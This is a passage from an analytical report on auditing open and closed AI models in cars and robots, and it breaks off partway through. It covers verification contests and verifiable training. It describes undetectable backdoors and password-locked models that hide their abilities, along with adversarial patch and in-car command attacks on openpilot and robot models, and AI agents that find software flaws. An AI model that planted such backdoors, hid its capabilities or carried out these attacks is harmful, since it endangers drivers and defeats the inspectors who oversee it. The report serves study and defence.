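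A proof assures the defender and leaves the attacker nothing to use within the range it covers. Anderson's model of testing has no equivalent, because further testing there only makes the remaining flaws rarer. A maker that retrains its network until the proof succeeds can rule out a whole range of attacks before publishing anything. The attacker still has an advantage, because an attack needs only one counterexample, while the defender needs a proof for every situation that matters. A counterexample is also easy to check, but an inspector has to trust the verifier that a proof is correct. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee Reluplex's results, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed.

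### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, on networks and properties that participants propose. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had thirteen tools and allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which had originally taken days (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The runner-up solved 3,108, and two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Good verifiers are evidently becoming easier to build, for both inspectors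 and attackers.

The gap between the contest's networks and openpilot's driving model is much wider in the properties to be verified than in size. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million weights, and openpilot's model has about 380 million. But the 18 queries about that classifier start from changes to a single pixel of a particular picture. A set of queries about an indoor robot's camera covered a movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a moving robot. Two vision transformers, a more modern kind of image network, had fewer than 80,000 weights each because the proposers had shrunk them to make verification possible, and they classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

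Makers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks are less accurate. One of the 2026 networks classified 57 per cent of small test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 35 per cent of the images would keep their correct label if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary modern classifier labels nearly all such images correctly, but with no proof that the labels would stay the same after changes of that size.

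A few of the networks include a model of how the machine moves, which brings the proofs closer to the safety of a physical system. For one set, which covers nine control tasks, the verifier checks whether a safety rule holds in every state within a range, not just in states near one example. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and track two to six quantities, such as position and speed. Another query concerns the stability of a drone, but the drone flies in only two dimensions and a small network models its physics. Such a proof applies to the real machine only if the model of its motion is accurate enough.

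Eight of the thirteen verifiers also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed verifier 94 times. This is partly because many verifiers analyse the network as if it used exact numbers, while the real network runs on rounded ones, so a borderline case may come out differently on the device. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check.

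Even a faster verifier could not prove that a driving network brakes for every pedestrian, because nobody has defined which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its five inputs have plain meanings and its output can be compared with a table of correct advice. For a driving network, an inspector can check whether slight changes to one photograph alter the output, but that is a much weaker guarantee than the one passengers care about.

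### Why weights are harder to trace than a binary

An inspector who cannot prove what a network does might instead check how it was made. This works well for ordinary software. In a reproducible build, the inspector compiles the published source code in a controlled environment and compares the result, bit by bit, with the distributed binary. If the two match, the binary came from that source, which people can read to see what the program does. Zingg and colleagues argue that both steps fail for large language models, however much the developer publishes.

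Comparing a retrained model's weights with the original's fails because two honest training runs rarely give identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor split them differently. Training repeats such sums many times, and each step builds on the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same network on three types of Nvidia processor with the same software, the same random seed and the settings that are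 supposed to make results repeatable, but the weights still diverged. An inspector who retrains a model and gets different weights therefore cannot tell whether the maker cheated or the hardware rounded differently.

Even if an inspector could afford to retrain a large model and the result matched the released weights exactly, the inspector would still have to check the training data, which are too extensive for anyone to examine in depth. The same is true of a driving network, which is trained on more video than anyone could watch. Zingg and colleagues cite experiments in which a few poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If an inspector found such documents, the developer could say that a stranger had put them on the web.

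### Tying weights to their training

Researchers have proposed several ways to show that particular weights came from a particular training run. The earliest of those that Zingg and colleagues review is *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps between saves and checks that the results are close enough to the saved weights. The scheme relies on training being hard to run backwards. Someone who had stolen only the final weights would have to invent a plausible training history, which was supposed to take as much computation as honest training.

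Proof-of-learning's weak point is that the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, because hardware differs, and a cheat can hide inside that tolerance. Later researchers produced convincing false histories with little computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concludes that nobody can make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a repair that adds tests of what the model has memorised, but the repair's inventors tried it only against single attacks, not combinations. The scheme was also designed for a different problem, which is settling disputes over who trained a model. A maker that trained its own model on data containing a backdoor could still produce an honest proof of learning.

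A zero-knowledge proof of training relies on cryptography instead of a tolerance. The trainer produces a mathematical certificate that it carried out the stated computation, and the certificate reveals nothing else, so the data can stay private. The obstacle is the time this takes. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needs 22 minutes for one training step on 16 inputs with a moderately sized image network. At that rate, a single pass through a million images would take more than two and a half years, and training usually makes many passes.

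Verifiable training controls rounding differences between machines so that an auditor can repeat a training run exactly. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and then round. Some values fall so close to a rounding boundary that two machines could round them differently, so the trainer records the direction used for these values and the auditor copies it. Both parties also keep a fingerprint of the weights at regular points. If their final fingerprints differ, they search for the first disagreement by comparing fingerprints at the midpoint of the run and then repeatedly halving the section that contains it. With a million recorded points, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first step on which they disagree, and a judge needs to rerun only that step. The method produced exact matches across three types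 of processor for models of 23 million and 117 million weights. However, the auditor still has to repeat the entire training run, and the trainer has to cooperate.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) divide the work of checking a training run among many people. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model of 1.61 billion weights using arithmetic that always adds in the same order, which is somewhat slower, and published the data, the code and the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, with either an Nvidia or an Apple processor, and should get exactly the published result. Somebody has to check each step, because if volunteers checked a random 90 per cent of them, a developer who had tampered with one step would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection.

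Zingg and colleagues accept that verifiable training works at OPEN-1B's size but doubt that it is practical yet for the largest language models. This is encouraging for cyber-physical systems, because OPEN-1B has about four times as many weights as openpilot's driving model. But the number of weights only partly determines how demanding verifiable training is, since training on video inside a learned simulator involves computations that OPEN-1B's training did not include.

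Attested training relies on hardware instead of repeating the training. The trainer runs the pipeline inside a protected area of the processor, which measures the code and signs a report with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The report also contains fingerprints of the data and the resulting weights, so a user can compare all of them with what the developer published. The user no longer has to trust the developer, but has to trust the chip manufacturer and that nobody has broken the protected area. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor destroys the guarantee. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have so far shown only that the method is workable for small models and for the further training of existing ones.

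Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show where the weights came from but not that the declared data were free of planted examples.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) identifies a limit on what inspection can achieve. It gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own records, but the company may have planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

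The first construction works with any model. The company adds a hidden check that treats some digits of the input as a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Someone who can only query the model cannot practically find any input on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. This guarantee does not cover an inspector who has the weights and might notice the signature check.

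Even that inspector cannot detect the second construction. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern that serves as the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from one trained honestly, even given the weights, the data and the random numbers. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which some modern encryption also depends. It covers two simple kinds of network, each with one layer of random features, and does not establish whether the same is possible for the deep networks that drive cars.

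The theorem is consistent with the proofs about ACAS Xu because it covers only efficient tests, and a verifier like Reluplex may need exponential time. If Reluplex finishes and proves that no change smaller than δ alters the advice in some situation, no backdoor can work there with a change that small, however the weights were produced. The theorem limits what inspectors can verify in networks too large for such a search. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust networks, and a dishonest trainer could make an indistinguishable twin in which every input has an adversarial example nearby. An efficient test that approved the robust network and rejected its twin would tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. An efficient test that never approves a bad network would therefore have to reject the robust one too.

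One reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor either. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, and both failed when finding the trigger amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

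The argument holds for any type of network and is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad examples into a maker's data. It helps less against a dishonest maker, who can alter the weights or the random numbers directly. Kaneko excludes both kinds of tampering from the result. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may exist after an accident but are hard to get before one.

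Goldwasser and colleagues discuss other defences. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly, and a proof of correct training would then prevent the backdoor in their second construction. OPEN-1B already derives every random draw from a short seed, which should leave a dishonest company little to adjust, especially if a public lottery chose the seed. These measures do not help a customer who also relies on the company to choose the training method. A customer could instead train the model a little further to try to erase the backdoor, but a signature-based one can survive this. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it.

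Inspectors can miss a backdoor even if it has not been proven undetectable. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting give the example of a hidden pattern that makes a self-driving car ignore other vehicles. The car's model performs normally on every input without the pattern. They consider it hard to guarantee that any public model is free of such hidden functions.

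### What access to the weights adds to an audit

An inspector without the weights can only try inputs and look at outputs (a black-box audit). The maker of a closed model can also offer one version for testing and supply another to customers. With published weights, an inspector can check that the tested file matches the released one by comparing their fingerprints. Zingg and colleagues list further white-box checks, such as looking for odd statistics in the weights, probing the network's internal activity, and repeating part of the training. If the data are public too, an inspector can search them for benchmark questions to see whether the maker trained the model on them.

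The verification contest gives a rough idea of how much access to the weights helps. SobolBox, which treated each network as a black box and searched by sampling and optimisation, found 355 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that reads the weights, found 1,007. These totals overstate the white-box method's advantage, because SuperSimple also took part in more of the benchmarks (17 against 11). When SuperSimple finds no counterexample, it can sometimes prove that none exists, while SobolBox can report only that a violation seems unlikely.

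Access to the weights can also help inspectors find abilities that a model does not normally show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes language models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. A tester who doesn't know the password will underrate such a model, but access to the weights allows a little further training, which may reveal the hidden ability. A comparable case in a physical system would be a vehicle controller with a driving mode that its maker had not disclosed.

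Access to the weights does not always give inspectors a large advantage. In the studies that Zingg and colleagues review, tests of whether a certain record was in a language model's training data work only marginally better with the weights than without them. They also report that detectors of poisoned models have had successes with and without access to the weights, but often fail when the poisoning has no specific trigger. The most useful white-box tool calculates which small change to an input would most alter the output, which is also the standard way to construct an adversarial example.

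### Which claims an outsider can check

The table assumes that the maker has published everything relevant, and takes the claims that an owner might want to confirm.

| Claim | Ordinary control code | Small network, such as ACAS Xu | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| This file is the one the maker published | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | Yes, by comparing fingerprints |
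| It came from the published source or training run | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Yes, if the maker used reproducible arithmetic | Shown for 1.61 billion weights, not for the largest models |
| It never breaks a precisely stated rule | Often, by reading, testing or proof | Often, by proof, in seconds to hours | Rarely, and only for tiny changes to chosen inputs |
| It contains no hidden behaviour | Largely, if competent people read it | Only where a proved rule excludes the behaviour | No |

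The first row concerns a file. To confirm that a particular car is running that file, inspectors need signed evidence from the car's hardware. The entries for control code also depend on the compiler and on whether anyone reads the code.

In a car that runs openpilot, outsiders can check the panda's steering limit more fully than any other property. If the code that enforces it is sound, the limit holds even when the driving network contains a backdoor. Outsiders still have to test the car to find out whether it will stay in its lane within that limit.

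## Experiments that attack open driving and robot models

A car can stay within the panda's steering limit and still leave its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, measured how quickly this can happen when someone tampers with the road surface. They attacked a December 2019 version of openpilot, in which a neural network located the lane lines and ordinary control code steered between them. They used a large road patch with grey marks that looked like dirt but made the network detect the lane as bending to one side.

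### A dirty patch of road

The researchers picked 40 ten-second clips from recordings of real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push the car once to the left and once to the right in each clip, which gave 80 scenarios. They added the patch to the video by computer and adjusted each frame to match where the car would have steered. An attack succeeded if the car crossed the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of drivers' average reaction time to a hazard. The car had to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road to cross that edge.

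At least 78 of the 80 attacks succeeded no matter how faint the marks were, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average. That is close to the time comma.ai gives for a car to drift one metre at the steering limit, so even with the limit, only a driver who reacts much faster than average would have enough time to respond.

The limit made the attack harder to design. At 45 miles per hour, fooling the network in a single frame could move the car by only 0.3 millimetres, so the patch had to work in successive frames as the car turned and its view changed. The researchers used the network's weights to work out which marks would bend the lane it detected, and a simple model of the car's motion to predict how the car would respond. They also needed the control code and footage from openpilot's camera. All of this was public or available from the car's specifications.

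Sato and colleagues compared the dirt-pattern patch with a simpler attack that doesn't need the weights. They tried a straight white line in every possible position across the same area and kept the one that worked best, which someone could in principle do with a closed system by trial and error. When the area was 36 metres long, the best line worked in 54 per cent of scenarios and the patch worked in all of them. At 12 metres, the line worked in 2.5 per cent and the patch in 66 per cent. The difference shows roughly how much the weights helped the attacker, though a better trial-and-error method might have narrowed it.

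Most of this testing was done on a computer. For a physical test, the team printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and put openpilot's camera in front of them. The resulting steering command was 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees the attack was designed to produce. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The team also fed the recorded effects of an attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even with automatic emergency braking switched on. Nobody drove over a full-size patch, because the team had no private track and could not ethically or legally use a public road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) reports a test closer to that, in which a pattern of sunlight and shadow made a real car carrying comma.ai's device leave its lane.

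The 2020 figures are out of date because openpilot no longer steers by the lane lines it detects. A new network may have similar weaknesses, but someone would have to look for them again.

### Attacks from inside the car

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, assumed that malicious software was already running in the car and could change openpilot's commands before they reached the steering and pedals. A road patch requires no such access to the car. The attack relied on openpilot's public source code, which reveals the format of its internal messages and the limits on each command, and on public files that decode the messages on the car's own network. It did not need the model's weights. The malicious software waited for a dangerous moment, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead, and then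 issued a harmful command that stayed within openpilot's limits.

The researchers ran 1,440 simulated drives. The attack caused a hazard in 83.4 per cent of them and a crash in 44.5 per cent. A hazard meant that the car followed too closely, stopped for no reason or left its lane. Only four drives produced a warning. Attacks of random length at random moments caused hazards in 39.8 per cent of drives.

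The simulated driver may have made the attack look more effective than it would be on the road. It took over after a warning, a command beyond the limits or a speed 10 per cent above the set speed, but it had no rule for reacting when the vehicle ahead got close, and a real driver might well have braked. The steering results depend less on the simulated driver, because the car reached a hazard in 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average, before a typical driver could have reacted. The simulation also left out the panda and the car's own emergency braking, although the researchers kept their commands within the panda's limits.

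In the same study, the simulated car crossed a lane line about once every two seconds even without an attack. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a defect in the control software, though a poor match between openpilot and the simulator could also have contributed.

Three of the same researchers worked on *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, which describes an attack on the part of openpilot that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This attack does need the weights, which the malicious software uses to calculate small changes to the live camera picture. The changes make the vehicle ahead seem farther away, so the car speeds up towards it. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, while random changes to the picture succeeded in 0.7 per cent.

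*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) points out that attack research has largely overlooked drivers and built-in safety systems. The cruise control study included both by adding a copy of the panda's checks and a simulated driver who also reacted to short following distances. The attack still succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs when emergency braking was off or used the same corrupted images, and in 48.7 per cent when emergency braking had its own camera.

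The researchers also changed the commands directly, as in the 2022 study. Comparing the two attacks gives an idea of how much the weights help an attacker who is already inside the car. With emergency braking off, changing the commands succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs, almost as often as changing the pictures. With emergency braking on, it succeeded in only 20.3 per cent, because the braking system could still detect the vehicle ahead. The weights therefore helped the attacker little in a car without emergency braking, but a great deal in one whose braking system shared a camera with openpilot.

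Neither study measured how hard it is to get malicious software into the car. If public source code makes that easier, or helps defenders prevent it, these figures don't include that effect.

### When fooling a component does not fool the car

Many attack studies test only a perception component, such as the network that finds stop signs in a picture. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether fooling that component also makes the car drive incorrectly. They printed altered stop signs from published attacks, filmed them on a real road, and measured how often four sign detectors missed them at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates. The car used a standard object tracker, a planner from Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, and the kind of speed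 control used in openpilot.

The most effective attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time against the detector it targeted. In the full system, none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The tracker kept track of the sign through the few frames the detector missed.

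The 71 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over distances of up to 45 metres, and that detector missed even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was about 66 per cent, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the size at which a sign appears as the car approaches. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The full system had therefore protected the car partly because earlier attacks were not designed for it. An attacker with the complete source code can test attacks on the tracker and planner as well as the detector, although a car's braking distance can be found without the code.

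More recent work finds the same gap. Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put pedestrians carrying adversarial patches in front of a complete simulated driving system. One pedestrian did not change the car's behaviour in any of 10 runs, and neither did two who stood still. Two who moved in coordination made the car stop in up to half of the runs, because the misleading signal lasted longer. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, adds that real systems switch between algorithms to suit the situation, and that even simple error tolerance can change the outcome of an attack.

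The gap may be narrower in systems where one network does most of the driving, as in recent versions of openpilot, because fewer later stages can correct its mistakes. *AD²* (2026) reports that an attacker with only limited black-box access degraded the performance of such systems in simulated traffic by attacking the camera.

### Tests on small vehicles

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on physical vehicles rather than in simulation. They used two small research vehicles that follow a track at walking pace, steered by a network trained on pictures of that track. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack, with 10 runs for each type of attack. The table gives results from the more powerful vehicle. Steering deviation is the average difference from normal steering, on the vehicle's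 own scale.

| Attack | Does it need the weights? | Steering deviation | Fall in frames processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.018 | – |
| Small changes to each picture, calculated in one step | Yes | 0.272 | 21% |
| Small changes to each picture, calculated in ten steps | Yes | 0.419 | 69% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | No | 0.274 | None |
| Steering output replaced | No | 0.723 | 0.3% |
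| Frames dropped | No | 0.083 | 75% |

A projector that shone false lane lines onto the track disturbed the steering as much as the one-step attack that used the network's weights. Replacing the network's output disturbed the steering more on average, but the results varied so much between runs that the average is unreliable. The ten-step attack ran on the vehicle's processor and made each attacked frame take about 35 times as long to process, so it also slowed the vehicle's reactions.

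These attacks therefore run on real hardware, and several work without any knowledge of the model. They are weaker evidence about road cars. Nguyen and colleagues used no defences and assumed, for every attack except the projector one, that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. They recorded changes in steering, but not whether the vehicle left the track or hit anything.

### From open models to closed cars

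Attacks made on one model often work on closely related models. Sato and colleagues made patches for three versions of openpilot with different network designs and tried each patch on the other versions, where it succeeded 63 per cent of the time on average. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches made on one open driving model worked on a related model with a somewhat different design about as well as patches made with knowledge of that model's weights. They also worked after the target model was trained further. A maker that starts from an open model may therefore still be exposed even if it keeps its improvements private.

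Commercial cars are a harder test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on the stop-sign study, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. These cars read traffic signs and show them to the driver, but their software is closed. The researchers used three published attacks and two open sign detectors to make altered stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs, then drove the cars past them at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

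Not every car could read both signs, so the team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and open detector, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when attacks built on one research model were used on another.

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. Neither used the attack that had looked most likely to transfer. That attack failed against all four cars tested here, although its original paper reported an 89.8 per cent transfer rate and success against an unnamed commercial car. One of the successful attacks had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time between research models. Results on open models were therefore a poor guide to which closed car would fail, both for attackers and for people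 assessing the danger.

This may be partly because many cars store detected signs in memory. In three of the four car models, a sign seen for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car might detect it. If an attack hides a sign in 70 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, it hides the sign in ten consecutive frames only about 3 per cent of the time. Missed detections tend to cluster, so the real chance would be higher, but still well below 70 per cent.

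Memory cannot explain all the results, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Memory also helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, since a single false detection may be enough. Wang and colleagues did not try that kind of attack on the commercial cars.

Their result doesn't show that closed cars are safe. An attack that works half the time may still fail three times in a row. The team also used the attacks as published, without adjusting them to each car as a patient attacker with a rented car could. However, none of the three attacks came with public code, so the team had to rebuild them from the papers with help from the original researchers.

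### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the blue cube", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA is a widely used model of this kind with public weights. Two groups used versions of OpenVLA to make adversarial patches, then tried the patches on other models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) aimed to disturb image features that different models share. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patches make the model fail to detect the real arm and treat the patch as the arm.

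In both studies the patch covered about 5 per cent of the image. The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks that the robot failed, averaged over the tested versions of each model.

| Study | Model under attack | Failures without the patch | Failures with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Other versions of OpenVLA | 28.7 | 99.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-oft-w, built on OpenVLA and trained on all the tasks | 1.8 | 94.3 |
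| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-oft, built on OpenVLA and trained separately for each group of tasks | 3.0 | 56.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | UniVLA, which represents movements differently | 5.1 | 73.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | CronusVLA, which uses several frames at a time | 8.3 | 21.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | π0, with a different design and training data | 8.0 | 14.0 |

The patches nearly always defeated other versions of OpenVLA but had a much smaller effect on π0. Attacks transferred best between similar models, as they did with the image classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues tested. Failure rates varied widely around the averages. The patch that made UniVLA fail every task in one group made it fail only 25 per cent in another. CronusVLA may have resisted the patches better because a sequence of frames gives it more evidence about where its arm is, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

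Fu and colleagues also tried an ordinary picture of a robot arm, which requires no knowledge of a model's weights. It raised failures from 16 to 66 per cent on one version of OpenVLA but hardly affected CronusVLA. When the researchers computed patches from real-world recordings and tested them in simulation, the picture caused more failures on average than any of the eight earlier attack methods, even though those methods had used OpenVLA's weights. Their own patch, which drew on both public weights and an understanding of what the models had in common, had an average failure rate of 64 per cent, against 23 for the picture.

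Both groups measured whether the robot failed its task, not whether the failure was dangerous. They counted dropping the cube the same as missing it, and neither tried to make the arm hit something. Nearly all the evidence also comes from simulation. Lu and colleagues tested a real robot arm on three tasks, three times each, and it failed every time. Nine trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the effect can occur outside a simulator.

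The targets in these studies were "black boxes" only because the researchers chose not to use their internals when making the patches. They ran every target in the simulator themselves. A company's private robot model might differ from OpenVLA as much as π0 does, or it might be a lightly modified copy, and an outsider often couldn't tell which.

### Why almost every target is open

Sato and colleagues chose openpilot partly because its public source code makes it convenient to study. That convenience does not make openpilot weaker than its competitors. If closed systems were twice as easy to fool, the published research could look much the same, because few researchers can run them in a simulator or measure what happens inside them. Even with four commercial cars to drive, Wang and colleagues could observe only what appeared on the display.

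Keeping code secret does not always stop researchers from attacking a system. Sato and colleagues cite researchers at the Chinese company Tencent who reverse engineered Tesla's closed Autopilot and used white stickers to make it follow a false lane on a road without lane lines. This attack was simpler than the dirty patch. A similar attack rarely worked on openpilot where real lane lines were present, but the two systems were never tested the same way.

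The openpilot and commercial sign-reader studies tested different attacks under different conditions, so the gap between their figures, 97.5 and 6.67 per cent, doesn't show how much openness helps an attacker. In the openpilot study, researchers designed each patch for a known network and a known stretch of road, and added it to the video digitally. In the commercial study, researchers printed ready-made attacks on a different kind of object and drove past them in real cars. The openpilot figure is closer to the best an attacker could hope for, and the commercial figure is closer to what an attacker gets without much effort.

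A fairer experiment would have two teams attack the same driving system and compare how long each takes to push the car out of its lane. One team would get the weights and source code, and the other only a sealed device. Openpilot would suit this well, since the organisers could withhold the files from one team and use a newly trained network that nobody had seen. They could also give a third team the files and ask it to find and repair weaknesses before the attacks began. None of the studies here included such a team, so they measure what openness gives attackers much better than what it gives defenders.

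## Experiments that search for software flaws with and without source code

A contest between a team with the source code and a team with a sealed device is easier to run for ordinary software than for a driving network, because the same AI agent can act as both teams. The result matters for physical systems because cars, drones and factory controllers still rely heavily on ordinary software. Anderson's factor λ, which measures how much harder flaws are to find without the source, is 3 to 5 for searches by people, but agents may have lowered it.

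### How an agent searches

An agent is a language model with access to tools. It issues a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Suppose it is looking for flaws in a program that opens pictures. It reads the code that loads a file and finds that the program sets aside memory according to the picture size stated at the start of the file. It hypothesizes that a file with a false size will make the program write beyond that memory. To test this, it creates such a file and opens it with the program. If the program crashes where the agent predicted, the agent has a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real. Otherwise, it revises the hypothesis or tries another part of the code.

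Researchers need to run the agent's input on the program to check that it causes a crash, because language models often report flaws that don't exist. They may also run the input on a repaired version. If only the old version crashes, the input has triggered the flaw that the repair removed. A proof of concept is still far from an exploit, because crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it.

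Without the source, the agent has to read the binary. A decompiler turns machine code back into code resembling the source, but it can't recover the programmers' comments, or the original names if the maker removed them before release. The rest of the procedure hardly changes, because a program crashes the same way whether or not its source is public.

### Searches with the source

AI agents with access to source code have quickly become better at triggering known flaws. In the CyberGym benchmark, an agent receives the source code of an open-source program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best agents succeeded in under 20 per cent of tasks at the start of 2025 and in over 85 per cent in 2026. Because the agent is given a description of each flaw, the score doesn't show what share of flaws it would find unaided.

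An agent can also have the right code and still reason badly about it. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program that reads scientific data files. The program takes a number n from the file, sets aside 8 bytes for each of n items, and then writes n items. If n is large enough, 8n exceeds the largest number the computer can store and wraps round to a small one, so the program sets aside far too little memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the source and found the relevant lines. Although the code it read included the factor of 8, it dismissed the flaw, reasoning that the memory and the number of items both depended on n and must therefore match.

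### Searches with only the binary

Most commercial software reaches its users as binaries. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on 20 Windows components that run with high privileges and accept requests from ordinary programs. The agents looked for races, in which two requests arrive almost at once and one discards memory that the other is still using. Of the 379 functions in these components that outside programs could call, 64 were vulnerable.

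Lee and colleagues' system, SLYP, found all 64, with two false alarms when it ran on the model GPT-5.4 and four on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Claude Code found 49. Both are general programming agents that had only basic tools for reading binaries. A conventional analysis program found at most 35, with 216 false alarms.

Three features of the test make the perfect score less impressive. The tested agents themselves had found most of the 64 flaws on the list, so a flaw that they all missed would not count against them. Lee and colleagues ran each agent three times and kept its best result for each component. Microsoft also publishes files that give many Windows functions their original names, so these binaries were easier to read than most. SLYP's new discoveries are stronger evidence. The team has reported 39 previously unknown Windows flaws to Microsoft and received $203,000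 in rewards.

To confirm the flaws, the agents had to write programs that made the Windows components crash. SLYP confirmed 27 of 40 cases (67.5 per cent) with Opus 4.6 and 23 with GPT-5.4. Codex and Claude Code confirmed none because they could not run their test programs and see the results. When Lee and colleagues gave them a tool for this, each confirmed 13 cases. With all of SLYP's tools, Codex confirmed 22 and Claude Code 26. None of the agents had the source code, so the difference came from having a usable way to run tests.

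### The same agent with and without the source

The *Veritas* study comes closest to a direct comparison. Zheng and colleagues collected 20 known memory flaws from ten open-source projects and compiled the programs into stripped binaries. They ran some agents on the source and others on the binaries. Their system, Veritas, traces how data from outside the program could reach a dangerous operation, uses a language model to assess each route, and then tries to trigger the suspected flaw.

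The cost column shows the reported cost per suspected flaw multiplied by the average number of suspected flaws per program. The researchers counted false alarms in only seven of the programs. For the general agents, they counted any finding that was not on their list as a false alarm.

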